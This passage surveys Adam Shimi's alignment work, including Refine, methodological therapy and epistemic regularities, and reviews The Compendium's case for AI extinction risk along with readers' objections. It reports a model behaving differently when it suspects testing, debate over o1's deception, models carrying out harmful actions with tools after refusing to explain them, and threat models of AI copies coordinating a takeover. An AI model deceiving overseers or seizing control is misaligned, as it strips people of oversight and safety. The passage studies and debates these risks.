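By 2022 Shimi was more worried about a shortage of ideas than a shortage of reviews. He set out his reasons in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). No existing approach looked to him like a full solution. He expected many of them to be "productive mistakes", ideas that fail as they stand but that others can build on. He also read the history of science as showing that answers to hard questions usually come from combining what many different attempts reveal, rather than from a lone genius. On this view, if nobody knows which approach will work, the field should try many different ones.

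One history he recommended, *Is Water H2O?* by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, covers the early years of atomic chemistry. John Dalton, who founded modern atomic theory, assumed water had one hydrogen atom instead of two, so he got the relative weight of oxygen wrong. His theory still allowed later chemists to find the error. Shimi also distinguished research that assembles lasting pieces, like a mosaic, from research that repeatedly writes over its earlier attempts, like a palimpsest.

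He saw three obstacles to more variety. Newcomers mostly learned from established researchers and absorbed their view of the problem. Many believed they first had to read all the literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning, none of which he thought necessary. And anyone who started alone got almost no feedback.

Refine was his attempt to get around all three. It was a three-month paid programme at Conjecture, modelled on start-up incubators. Money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. Shimi selected first for persistence and resourcefulness, then for unusual ideas, and only third for an understanding of alignment. He mentored the participants himself, as a generalist who could find both value and problems in almost any approach without recruiting people to his own.

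The participants spent two weeks on the philosophy of science and the epistemology of alignment, including epistemological vigilance, and ten weeks producing ideas. Each would bring an idea to Shimi and discuss with him what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If the idea led nowhere or was not a priority, the participant wrote it up and started on another. Otherwise, they took up the questions from that discussion in the next round.

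Refine's first cohort ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. It had five members: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. They posted about 25 times on the Alignment Forum. The posts listed on the Forum's *Refine* page include a proposal by Bricman for tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, and a post by Chin that approaches AI safety as a safety engineering problem. Chin also wrote *I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time*.

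Shimi had aimed to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own, like Christiano, Kosoy and Wentworth. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he scored the result 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working on an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and several alignment researchers told Shimi the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. He noted that some participants had worked in the field before they arrived, and that some outside feedback was negative.

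He blamed the design. He had advertised on websites and chat groups linked to effective altruism and the rationalist community, so the applicants were alike in many ways. There was "no way", he wrote, that he would have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants did well on the traits that independent research requires, such as coping with its emotional and material difficulties, but each needed to improve on at least one. He had also spent much of the teaching on his own ideas about unbounded optimization and vigilance, when a survey of the field and exercises in finding holes in models of alignment would have helped more.

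Shimi gave three reasons for not running another cohort, the first being that doing it properly would take more effort. The second was that SERI MATS, a training programme that places newcomers with established researchers, was already producing conceptual researchers and seemed open to using some of Refine's ideas. The third was that he thought his epistemology team at Conjecture was doing more fundamental and more neglected work. He had also come to doubt Refine's aim, because training new researchers to find out what would solve alignment leaves the hardest question to the next generation. When a reader asked whether anyone should build a second Refine, he answered that the main thing other programmes might still miss was reaching people with very different backgrounds.

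Refine's score of 0 out of 5 is weak evidence about pluralism, because the programme did not produce the variety Shimi wanted and so could not show whether variety helps. The score is also hard to judge as a measure of the programme itself, since few people anywhere develop a new research agenda in three months. Another reader asked whether SERI MATS or similar programmes had comparable figures. Without them, it is hard to tell whether 0 out of 5 is unusual.

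Roman Leventov challenged pluralism more directly in 2023, in a comment on how SERI MATS should train people. He argued that with limited resources and little time, the field should develop five to seven conceptual approaches, or even fewer. He thought three or four scientifically sound approaches, used together, would cover almost all the complexity of human values, and that it would hardly matter which ones. He also argued that approaches that already had momentum were more likely to be used in real systems.

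A director of SERI MATS replied that the programme aimed to combine broad knowledge, technical depth and good epistemology, and did not try to maximize originality either. He personally disagreed with Shimi less than Leventov did, because he saw some chance that alignment would need a radically new paradigm. He worried, among other things, that aligning a system tends to make it less competitive, so other people's unaligned systems could outcompete it. Leventov doubted this, giving it about a 10% chance of being right.

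Their disagreement depends on whether the existing approaches share a weakness. If each fails for different reasons, using a handful together may make up for their individual weaknesses, as Leventov expects. But if they all fail on systems that can deceive their overseers, for example, adding more of the same kind won't help. Leventov did not say how to measure what share of human values a set of approaches covers. Shimi's argument from history is also incomplete. It shows that variety has often helped over decades, but he thought alignment researchers might not have that long.

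### Methodological therapy

The epistemology team that Shimi chose over Refine consisted of him, Lucas Teixeira and Daniel Clothiaux. They wanted better models of how research produces knowledge, but had struggled to explain how such models would help anyone soon. Their answer was the agenda Shimi set out in *Methodological Therapy* (2022). He credited Teixeira with the focus on researchers' mental habits and the interviews, and Clothiaux with widening the range of alternatives and many insights from the literature.

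The team interviewed alignment researchers including Wentworth, Kosoy, Hubinger, Abram Demski and Byrnes about where their time went. The researchers often described running experiments, formalizing intuitions, unifying separate insights and proving theorems as difficult and time-consuming. The team suspected that researchers sometimes do these things out of habit, so speeding them up might not be the best way to help. They called a way of working a "cached methodology" when someone once chose it for a reason and now follows it as though there were no other. An example is the belief that one must prove a statement to learn whether it is true.

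Their historical cases were meant to show that scientists have managed without each of the four. Michael Faraday, for instance, used careful experiments and drawings of lines of force to work out the main principles of electromagnetism without formalizing them. The therapy would consist of finding out what a researcher was trying to achieve and which habits they were following, then showing them how past scientists had reached similar aims by other means. The name comes from Bachelard, who compared uncovering such habits to psychoanalysis.

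Linsefors, who had been in the Refine cohort, objected that the examples do not support the conclusion. She said each uses at least one of the four activities, so they could equally well show that the activities matter. Faraday, for example, relied on experiments but not formalization. She added that physicists divide the labour, so one person can skip a step because someone else does it. Shimi answered that the activities are often valuable, and that he was arguing against the belief that science always requires a particular one of them. Linsefors agreed but thought this was obvious. If it wasn't, she said, a lot of science must be imitation of what science is supposed to look like.

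She then wondered why curious people would work that way. During her own physics PhD, she started with the method her supervisor gave her and tried to understand the reasons for it, but spent less time on its assumptions than she wanted, partly because of the pressure to publish. She thought good epistemics depended above all on having no competing incentives. If that is right, therapy would do little for researchers who already know their methods are questionable but have no time to examine them.

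Shimi recognized that the therapy could do harm, because a researcher's other habits will have adapted to the one it removes. He therefore planned to begin by making people aware of their methods and the alternatives, and to leave replacing methods until late. The team intended to try this first with Conjecture's interpretability researchers and the Refine participants. But Conjecture moved to a new research direction in November 2022, two months after Shimi published the agenda, and many of the interpretability researchers later left.

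In 2023, outside critics of Conjecture published a long assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. They called most of Conjecture's public research low quality, with unclear assumptions and too little evidence, and recommended internal peer review before publication. Shimi had wanted something close to this for the whole field two years earlier. The three outputs they examined in detail were a framework for understanding language models, a study of how neural networks represent information and a policy on dangerous information. None came from the epistemology team. For Refine, they relied on Shimi's own account and concluded that the program had apparently missed its goals. Their general complaint still applies to methodological therapy, because there is a plausible explanation of how the agenda would help but no test of whether it does.

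### Why methods work in some fields and not in others

Shimi continued to explore the subject in a blog he eventually named For Methods, in answer to *Against Method* by the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Feyerabend argued that no single method accounts for the success of science, and concluded that "anything goes". Shimi agrees that no single method accounts for it, but thinks the many methods people use still have a structure that can be explained.

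His explanation starts from a puzzle that he found in *Physics Avoidance* (2017) by the philosopher Mark Wilson. Most real problems involve far more variables than a person or even a supercomputer can handle, yet people build bridges and cook good meals. They manage it through shortcuts, and a shortcut only works if the world has some feature that makes the rest of the calculation unnecessary. A cook can usually ignore exact proportions, for instance, because small differences do not spoil the dish. Shimi calls such features "epistemic regularities". In *My model of epistemology* he lists several that physicists enjoy and other people often do not:

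| Regularity | In most of physics | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeability | One electron behaves like any other | People often cannot stand in for one another |
| Simple functions | An unknown relation is probably a polynomial, an exponential or something similar | Generative AI models need billions of parameters |
| Stable phenomena | An experiment does not permanently change what it studies | Economic policies change the economy |
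| Independence from models | Having a theory does not alter the phenomenon | People who learn a theory in psychology or economics may act on it |

The last two also cause problems in alignment. A model that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, does not stay the same while researchers study it.

In *A Methodologist's Apology*, written after he renamed the blog, Shimi argues that methods succeed by exploiting regularities. He thinks hard problems stay open because they lack regularities that people know how to exploit, and that methods from successful fields fail elsewhere when the regularities they depend on are missing. He therefore expects physicists to do badly on alignment, medicine and the social sciences, however clever they are.

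He hopes this will eventually let people see which parts of a method matter, and so which changes to it are safe. His example is scurvy, which the Royal Navy had almost eliminated by giving sailors lemon juice. Nobody knew that the cure was vitamin C, so limes seemed as good as lemons, and the disease returned on polar voyages as late as 1910.

Shimi lists alignment among his examples of failure, alongside nutrition and the decay of institutions. He remarks in passing that "AI Alignment has made next to no progress in ten years", but does not say what he would count as progress. He had himself explained theoretical advances from those years, including infra-Bayesianism, and developers have since found training methods that greatly reduce misbehaviour in tests. His claim is easier to defend if progress means knowing how to align a system more capable than people, since neither the theoretical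 work nor the test results establish how to do that.

Shimi's explanation in terms of regularities also risks being circular, because one can attribute any method's success to regularities and any field's lack of progress to their absence. People trained in physics do sometimes succeed in other fields, as Francis Crick and Max Delbrück did when they helped to found molecular biology. Shimi could say that heredity turned out to have the right regularities, but that would support his theory only if someone could have used it to predict this beforehand.

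A real test would therefore have to name the regularities that a method needs, check whether a new field has them, and predict the result before anyone tries the method there. The first cases he planned to study look promising for this. Biologists reconstruct the family tree of species in much the same way that linguists do for languages and scholars do for manuscripts. All three descend from earlier ones with small changes, and researchers can check for that regularity in advance.

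For alignment, someone could take a training method that works on current models, state what it depends on, and predict which later models it will fail on. Shimi also thinks that people can build regularities into what they make. Designers of programming languages do this when they restrict what a program may contain so that software can check it automatically. If developers restricted an AI system in a similar way and familiar methods then began to work on it, that would support him. It would count against him if familiar methods worked on a system that lacked the regularities they were supposed to need.

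Either test requires a list of known regularities and the methods that rely on them. Shimi calls this list the biggest missing piece of his model. He has started writing one several times but has usually given up because the task is so large. He agreed with a reader who told him that concrete case studies would teach inexperienced researchers more than his abstract posts. He said he wrote abstractly to keep publishing, because he tended to abandon a piece after about a week if he tried to make every argument detailed and concrete.

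## The Compendium: its case for AI extinction risk and the replies to it, 2024–2026

Shimi wrote his blog on methods for researchers, but *The Compendium* (2024) is for readers with no technical background and asks them to help stop the race to build AGI. Shimi wrote it with Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti. Leahy and Alfour co-founded Conjecture, and Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns against building AI far more capable than people. All five put their names to the document's claims, and Shimi answered some of the criticism under his own name.

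He had considered such a campaign two years earlier, in a footnote to his essay on epistemological vigilance. If researchers found good reasons to think alignment impossible, he wrote, they should spell these out, check them, and look for the best ways to convince everyone to stop "the race to extinction". *The Compendium* calls for a stop on the basis of a weaker claim. Its authors suspect there is too little time to achieve alignment, but they do not say that it is impossible.

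### The argument

In the summary they posted with the document, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue in five steps:

1. Nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, so people must judge by what they observe, which is that AI capabilities are rising fast and overtaking human benchmarks.
2. Once an AI can do every task that a person can do on a computer, it can also do AI research.
3. It will then quickly become superintelligent, and later so powerful that "god" is the best description of it.
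4. People will be unable to control such systems, which will reshape the world without caring what happens to humanity.
5. Living safely alongside them requires breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that resist scientific understanding. The authors suspect that there is not enough time.

Only the fifth step comes with a hedge.

### Judging by the trend

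*The Compendium* dismisses most of the debate about whether AGI is possible as pseudoscience, because no theory exists that could settle it. Connor Leahy, a co-author, also discussed the need for a science of intelligence, and the idea that developers "grow" modern AI rather than write it, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024).

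The lack of a theory is a problem for *The Compendium* too. A trend shows that capabilities have risen, but not where they will stop or how systems far beyond today's will behave, which is what steps 3 and 4 predict. Shimi himself had warned, in his list of assumptions, against taking it for granted that the future will resemble the present. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no one has a scientific way to work out the odds of extinction. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, reproduces experts' estimates ranging from 0% for Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, to more than 95% for Yudkowsky.

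Whether the trend continues also depends on resources. *The Compendium* named electricity as the most likely obstacle, and said that data centres training modern AI can use as much of it in a year as 1,000 average US households. A LessWrong reader checked this figure. An average household uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, or 1.23 kilowatts on average. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, like the one Elon Musk's xAI had in Memphis, draws about 150 megawatts, the same as a little over 121,000 households.

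The authors might have meant the energy for a single training run. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, the reader put that at about 41 million kilowatt-hours, a year's supply for 3,800 households. But power limits how large a cluster anyone can run, because the grid has to supply all of it at once. The original figure was therefore too low by a factor of more than 100, and it understated the obstacle the authors considered most likely. Shimi replied that they would check the maths and, if the reader was right, change both the numbers and the reasoning.

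Another mistake made progress look faster than it was. A footnote compared the cost of training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in 2019 ($43,000) and in 2024 ($20), but the $20 figure was for a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. Training the full model in 2024 cost about $250, so the price had fallen about 170-fold, not 2,000-fold. Shimi corrected the footnote and said the point still stood, which is fair, since a 170-fold fall in five years is still very steep.

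### From AI research to superintelligence

The Compendium says a system about as smart as humanity could pass every human scientific frontier within weeks or months. One reader found this possible but very uncertain, and objected that the document seemed to assume a sudden jump soon after AI reached rough benchmarks of AGI.

Amadori and colleagues describe the reasoning behind such forecasts. Once AI systems do most AI research, the abilities of human experts no longer limit its pace. A shortage of computing power or energy could still slow it, but AI might ease that shortage by speeding up the design and production of better chips.

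The shortage matters a great deal for the argument because *The Compendium* says that resources, not insights, hold AI progress back. Automated researchers would mainly supply insights, which could get more out of existing chips, but new chip factories, data centres and power stations take time to build. So even if step 2 is true, the jump in step 3 could take much longer than a few months.

### Whether people could stay in control

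The Compendium supports step 4 by comparing AI with humanity. People have caused the current wave of extinctions, the Holocene extinction, mostly without wishing other species harm. The comparison rests on a general principle that powerful entities control weaker ones, which can resist only if the powerful ones are less powerful than they seemed.

The Compendium illustrates its argument with chess ratings. It gives an average player, rated 1200, one chance in a million against a grandmaster rated 2500, and essentially none against the best program, rated 3600. The standard rating formula is less extreme. It gives the average player an expected score of about 1 in 1,800 against the grandmaster and one in a million against the program. A reader objected that chess is perfectly predictable and the world is chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could not foresee everything. That is true, but people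 cannot foresee everything either, and an AI would only have to predict events better than they do.

Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with extinct species, pointing out that as people became more intelligent, they also created nature reserves and began trying to bring back the mammoth. This shows that a powerful species can come to value weaker ones, but it gives little reassurance that humans would keep control, since animals in a reserve survive only as long as people want them to.

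The most detailed objection was to the principle itself. One reader noted that most armies could overthrow their governments but don't, even though nobody can read or edit a general's mind, and that a driver can control a truck many times their own size. The reader saw no reason why a powerful AI should lack a similar means of control.

A second reader answered that an army is not one agent. A US general who ordered troops to storm the Capitol would need subordinates to go along, but they would report the plot. A third reader applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a billion copies of some future model would also have to organize a coup, avoid detection and keep power afterwards. This reader expected AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but probably by lawful means.

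Another reader, rather than the authors, replied that a developer can copy a model millions of times and give every copy the same additional training, which nobody can do with people. The copies would have very similar values, and merging two models is far easier than merging two brains. The reader also doubted that trade would protect people, because once AI labour is cheaper than human labour, the only things worth taking from people are their land and capital.

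Copying removes much of what makes a human conspiracy difficult, but it does not guarantee a common aim, because copies that work for different companies follow different instructions. The reply is strongest for copies that a single system makes for its own purposes. The lawful route is more an objection to a sudden coup than to step 4. The reader who proposed it accepted that people might end up as dependent on AIs as stray cats and dogs are on people, though people might also keep up by enhancing their own minds. Amadori and colleagues count such a gradual handover among the ways humanity could lose control.

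Several readers complained that The Compendium explains that an indifferent AI would be dangerous, but not clearly why a powerful AI would be indifferent. One noted that chatbots already know a lot about human values and usually act on them, and asked why a small difference in values should do more harm as the AI becomes more powerful. Shimi, posting as adamShimi, acknowledged that several people had found this part too thin, very technical readers more often than others, and said that the authors were working on it.

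His 2022 paperclip example suggests an answer. It explains how the same flaw gets worse as a system gains power, but only if the system pursues its target relentlessly. Another critic of *The Compendium* denied that modern AI systems behave this way.

### Solving alignment in time

*The Compendium* describes alignment as several hard problems: finding out what people want, reconciling the wishes of different cultures and countries, and predicting the consequences of acting on those wishes, which the authors think requires better science in every technical field.

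One reader suggested ways around two of these. Developers could align AI to a constitution with rules for settling conflicts and making amendments, so nobody would need to resolve every disagreement first. This makes the problem smaller, but people would still have to agree on the constitution. The reader also suggested asking the AI what it knows about a plan's consequences. That depends on getting honest answers from a system that may know more than its supervisors, the difficulty Christiano's work on universality was meant to address.

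Developers might also use AI to do the alignment research. The Compendium replies that people would still have to check the work, like preschoolers reviewing a million Einsteins. One reader expected something closer to smart scientists reviewing smarter ones, who must reveal their thinking as they go and pass tests in extreme situations. The answer depends largely on step 3, because reviewers can use each generation of AI to help check the next if AI takes years to pull ahead, but not if it takes weeks.

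The Compendium also argues that current training methods teach a system not to show bad behaviour without fixing its cause, and compares this to whack-a-mole. One reader objected that good behaviour does carry over to new situations. Another pointed to three papers from 2024, which found that models that refuse to explain how to do something harmful will often do it themselves when they have the tools. A third reader replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused in 85% of cases. Anthropic's later experiments suggest that how far good behaviour carries over depends on the training.

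### Who drives the race

Leahy and colleagues blame the AI race on well-funded individuals who believe that AI will bring extreme power to whoever builds it first, and that building it is the main task of our time. Because progress now depends more on resources than on new insights, these individuals need the money of large technology companies, which have backed them. Leahy and colleagues expected governments to follow. They accuse the racers of undermining regulation, cutting corners on safety and stoking conflict between countries to justify going faster.

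The Compendium also says that the barrier to entry is low and falling. A reader pointed out that this is true only of building what others have already built. Staying at the frontier takes ever more resources, and the reader thought a capability was most dangerous when it first appeared, before anyone had experience managing it.

Alfour and Miotti returned to the motives for racing in a 2026 paper with Alex Amadori and Eva Behrens. The paper divides expert opinion into three doctrines. The "dominance" doctrine holds that the first to build superintelligence will be able to overpower every rival easily. The "extinction" doctrine, for which the paper cites *The Compendium*, holds that nobody will be able to control superintelligence. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work but leaves economies and states recognizable. The authors admit that many experts hedge between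 the three.

The dominance and extinction views are mostly similar on how fast and how far AI will develop, but differ on whether its builders will learn to control it in time. This is a problem for *The Compendium*, because anyone who accepts its first three steps but not the last two has a reason to join the race. The case for stopping therefore rests on the last two steps, on control and alignment, and readers found the argument for the first of these the weakest.

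### Safety work and warning signs

The Compendium argues that technical safety research is not on track and that the companies in the race have co-opted much of it. It says interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, can help developers build stronger models. It describes scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising systems that are hard for people to check, as another form of whack-a-mole that helps Anthropic build profitable chatbots. A reader replied that the document does not explain how interpretability would speed up the race, and that scalable oversight covers too many methods to dismiss together.

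The same reader objected to how *The Compendium* treats Anthropic. *The Compendium* contrasts the release of Claude with Anthropic's statement that it generally avoids publishing work that would advance AI capabilities. In the sentences that follow that statement, Anthropic explains that it held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and released Claude only once the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. Anthropic had not hidden that decision or promised otherwise, though one can still dislike it.

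On governance, The Compendium mainly criticizes what it calls the reactive framework, in which developers continue until a system shows a dangerous capability. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since most risky industries must show that they are safe before anyone is hurt. The Compendium also doubts that a warning would unite people, because they tend to dispute a threshold just as AI reaches it. The reader replied that company safety policies are not reactive, since they set danger levels and the required protections in advance. That is a good point about the policies' design, but The Compendium had also objected that companies can amend them and that no government enforces them. The reader agreed that the lack of an enforcement plan was bad.

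*The Compendium* illustrated a disputed warning with reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had been deceptive. Another reader thought this misrepresented the critics, who had objected that the tests measured what o1 could do, not what it was inclined to do, and that the testers had induced the deception. One author replied that several people had said the same, and that they would reread the sources and either clarify or correct the criticism. The dispute shows how hard it is to agree on a warning sign, but the critics were asking a reasonable question about the evidence, not moving the threshold.

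### What the authors want people to do

*The Compendium* calls for opposition to the AI race and for global governance mature enough to develop the technology carefully and justly. Its suggestions for individuals are much smaller, including posting on Twitter and talking with friends. One reader contrasted these with its claim that nearly everyone is approaching the world's most important problem wrongly, and wanted more ambitious examples, such as researchers who had left technical work to advise policymakers.

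One author said they had cut a closing section on how civic action, communication and coordination would add up to preventing extinction, because they could not make it clear enough in time. They had written mainly for people new to the subject and hoped that more experienced readers would contact them. This explains the modest list, but without the closing section the first version had no account of how individual action would lead to global governance.

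Readers also criticized the tone. The prologue refers to "machines of hateful competition" and warns that evil triumphs if the reader does nothing. One reader suggested replacing "hateful" with "indifferent", and worried that people would think the authors were accusing AI developers of wanting to do harm. Shimi answered that the adversarial tone was "an explicit choice", in contrast to the rest of the document, and that the authors were waiting to see whether it put people off. "Indifferent" would have matched their argument better, since The Compendium says that the danger does not come from malice.

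A harsher critic predicted that the document would not reach a large audience. The critic argued that the public had heard the arguments about alignment and ignored them because it found them unconvincing, and that a movement whose protests drew fewer than a dozen people could not bring about global controls. By September 2026 the public was paying attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely estimate the risk of extinction. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, triggered the panic. This counts against the critic's explanation for why the public had ignored alignment, but it is not evidence that *The Compendium* changed many minds.

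Politicians have taken up parts of the programme. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to an article in *Reason* that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. The Compendium calls for similar measures within a single country, but argues that the race needs global governance.

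In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Such an agreement would set conditions for developing AI rather than forbid superintelligence. The proposal rests on the assumption that people can keep control of AI if they insist on it, which *The Compendium* denies in its fourth step.
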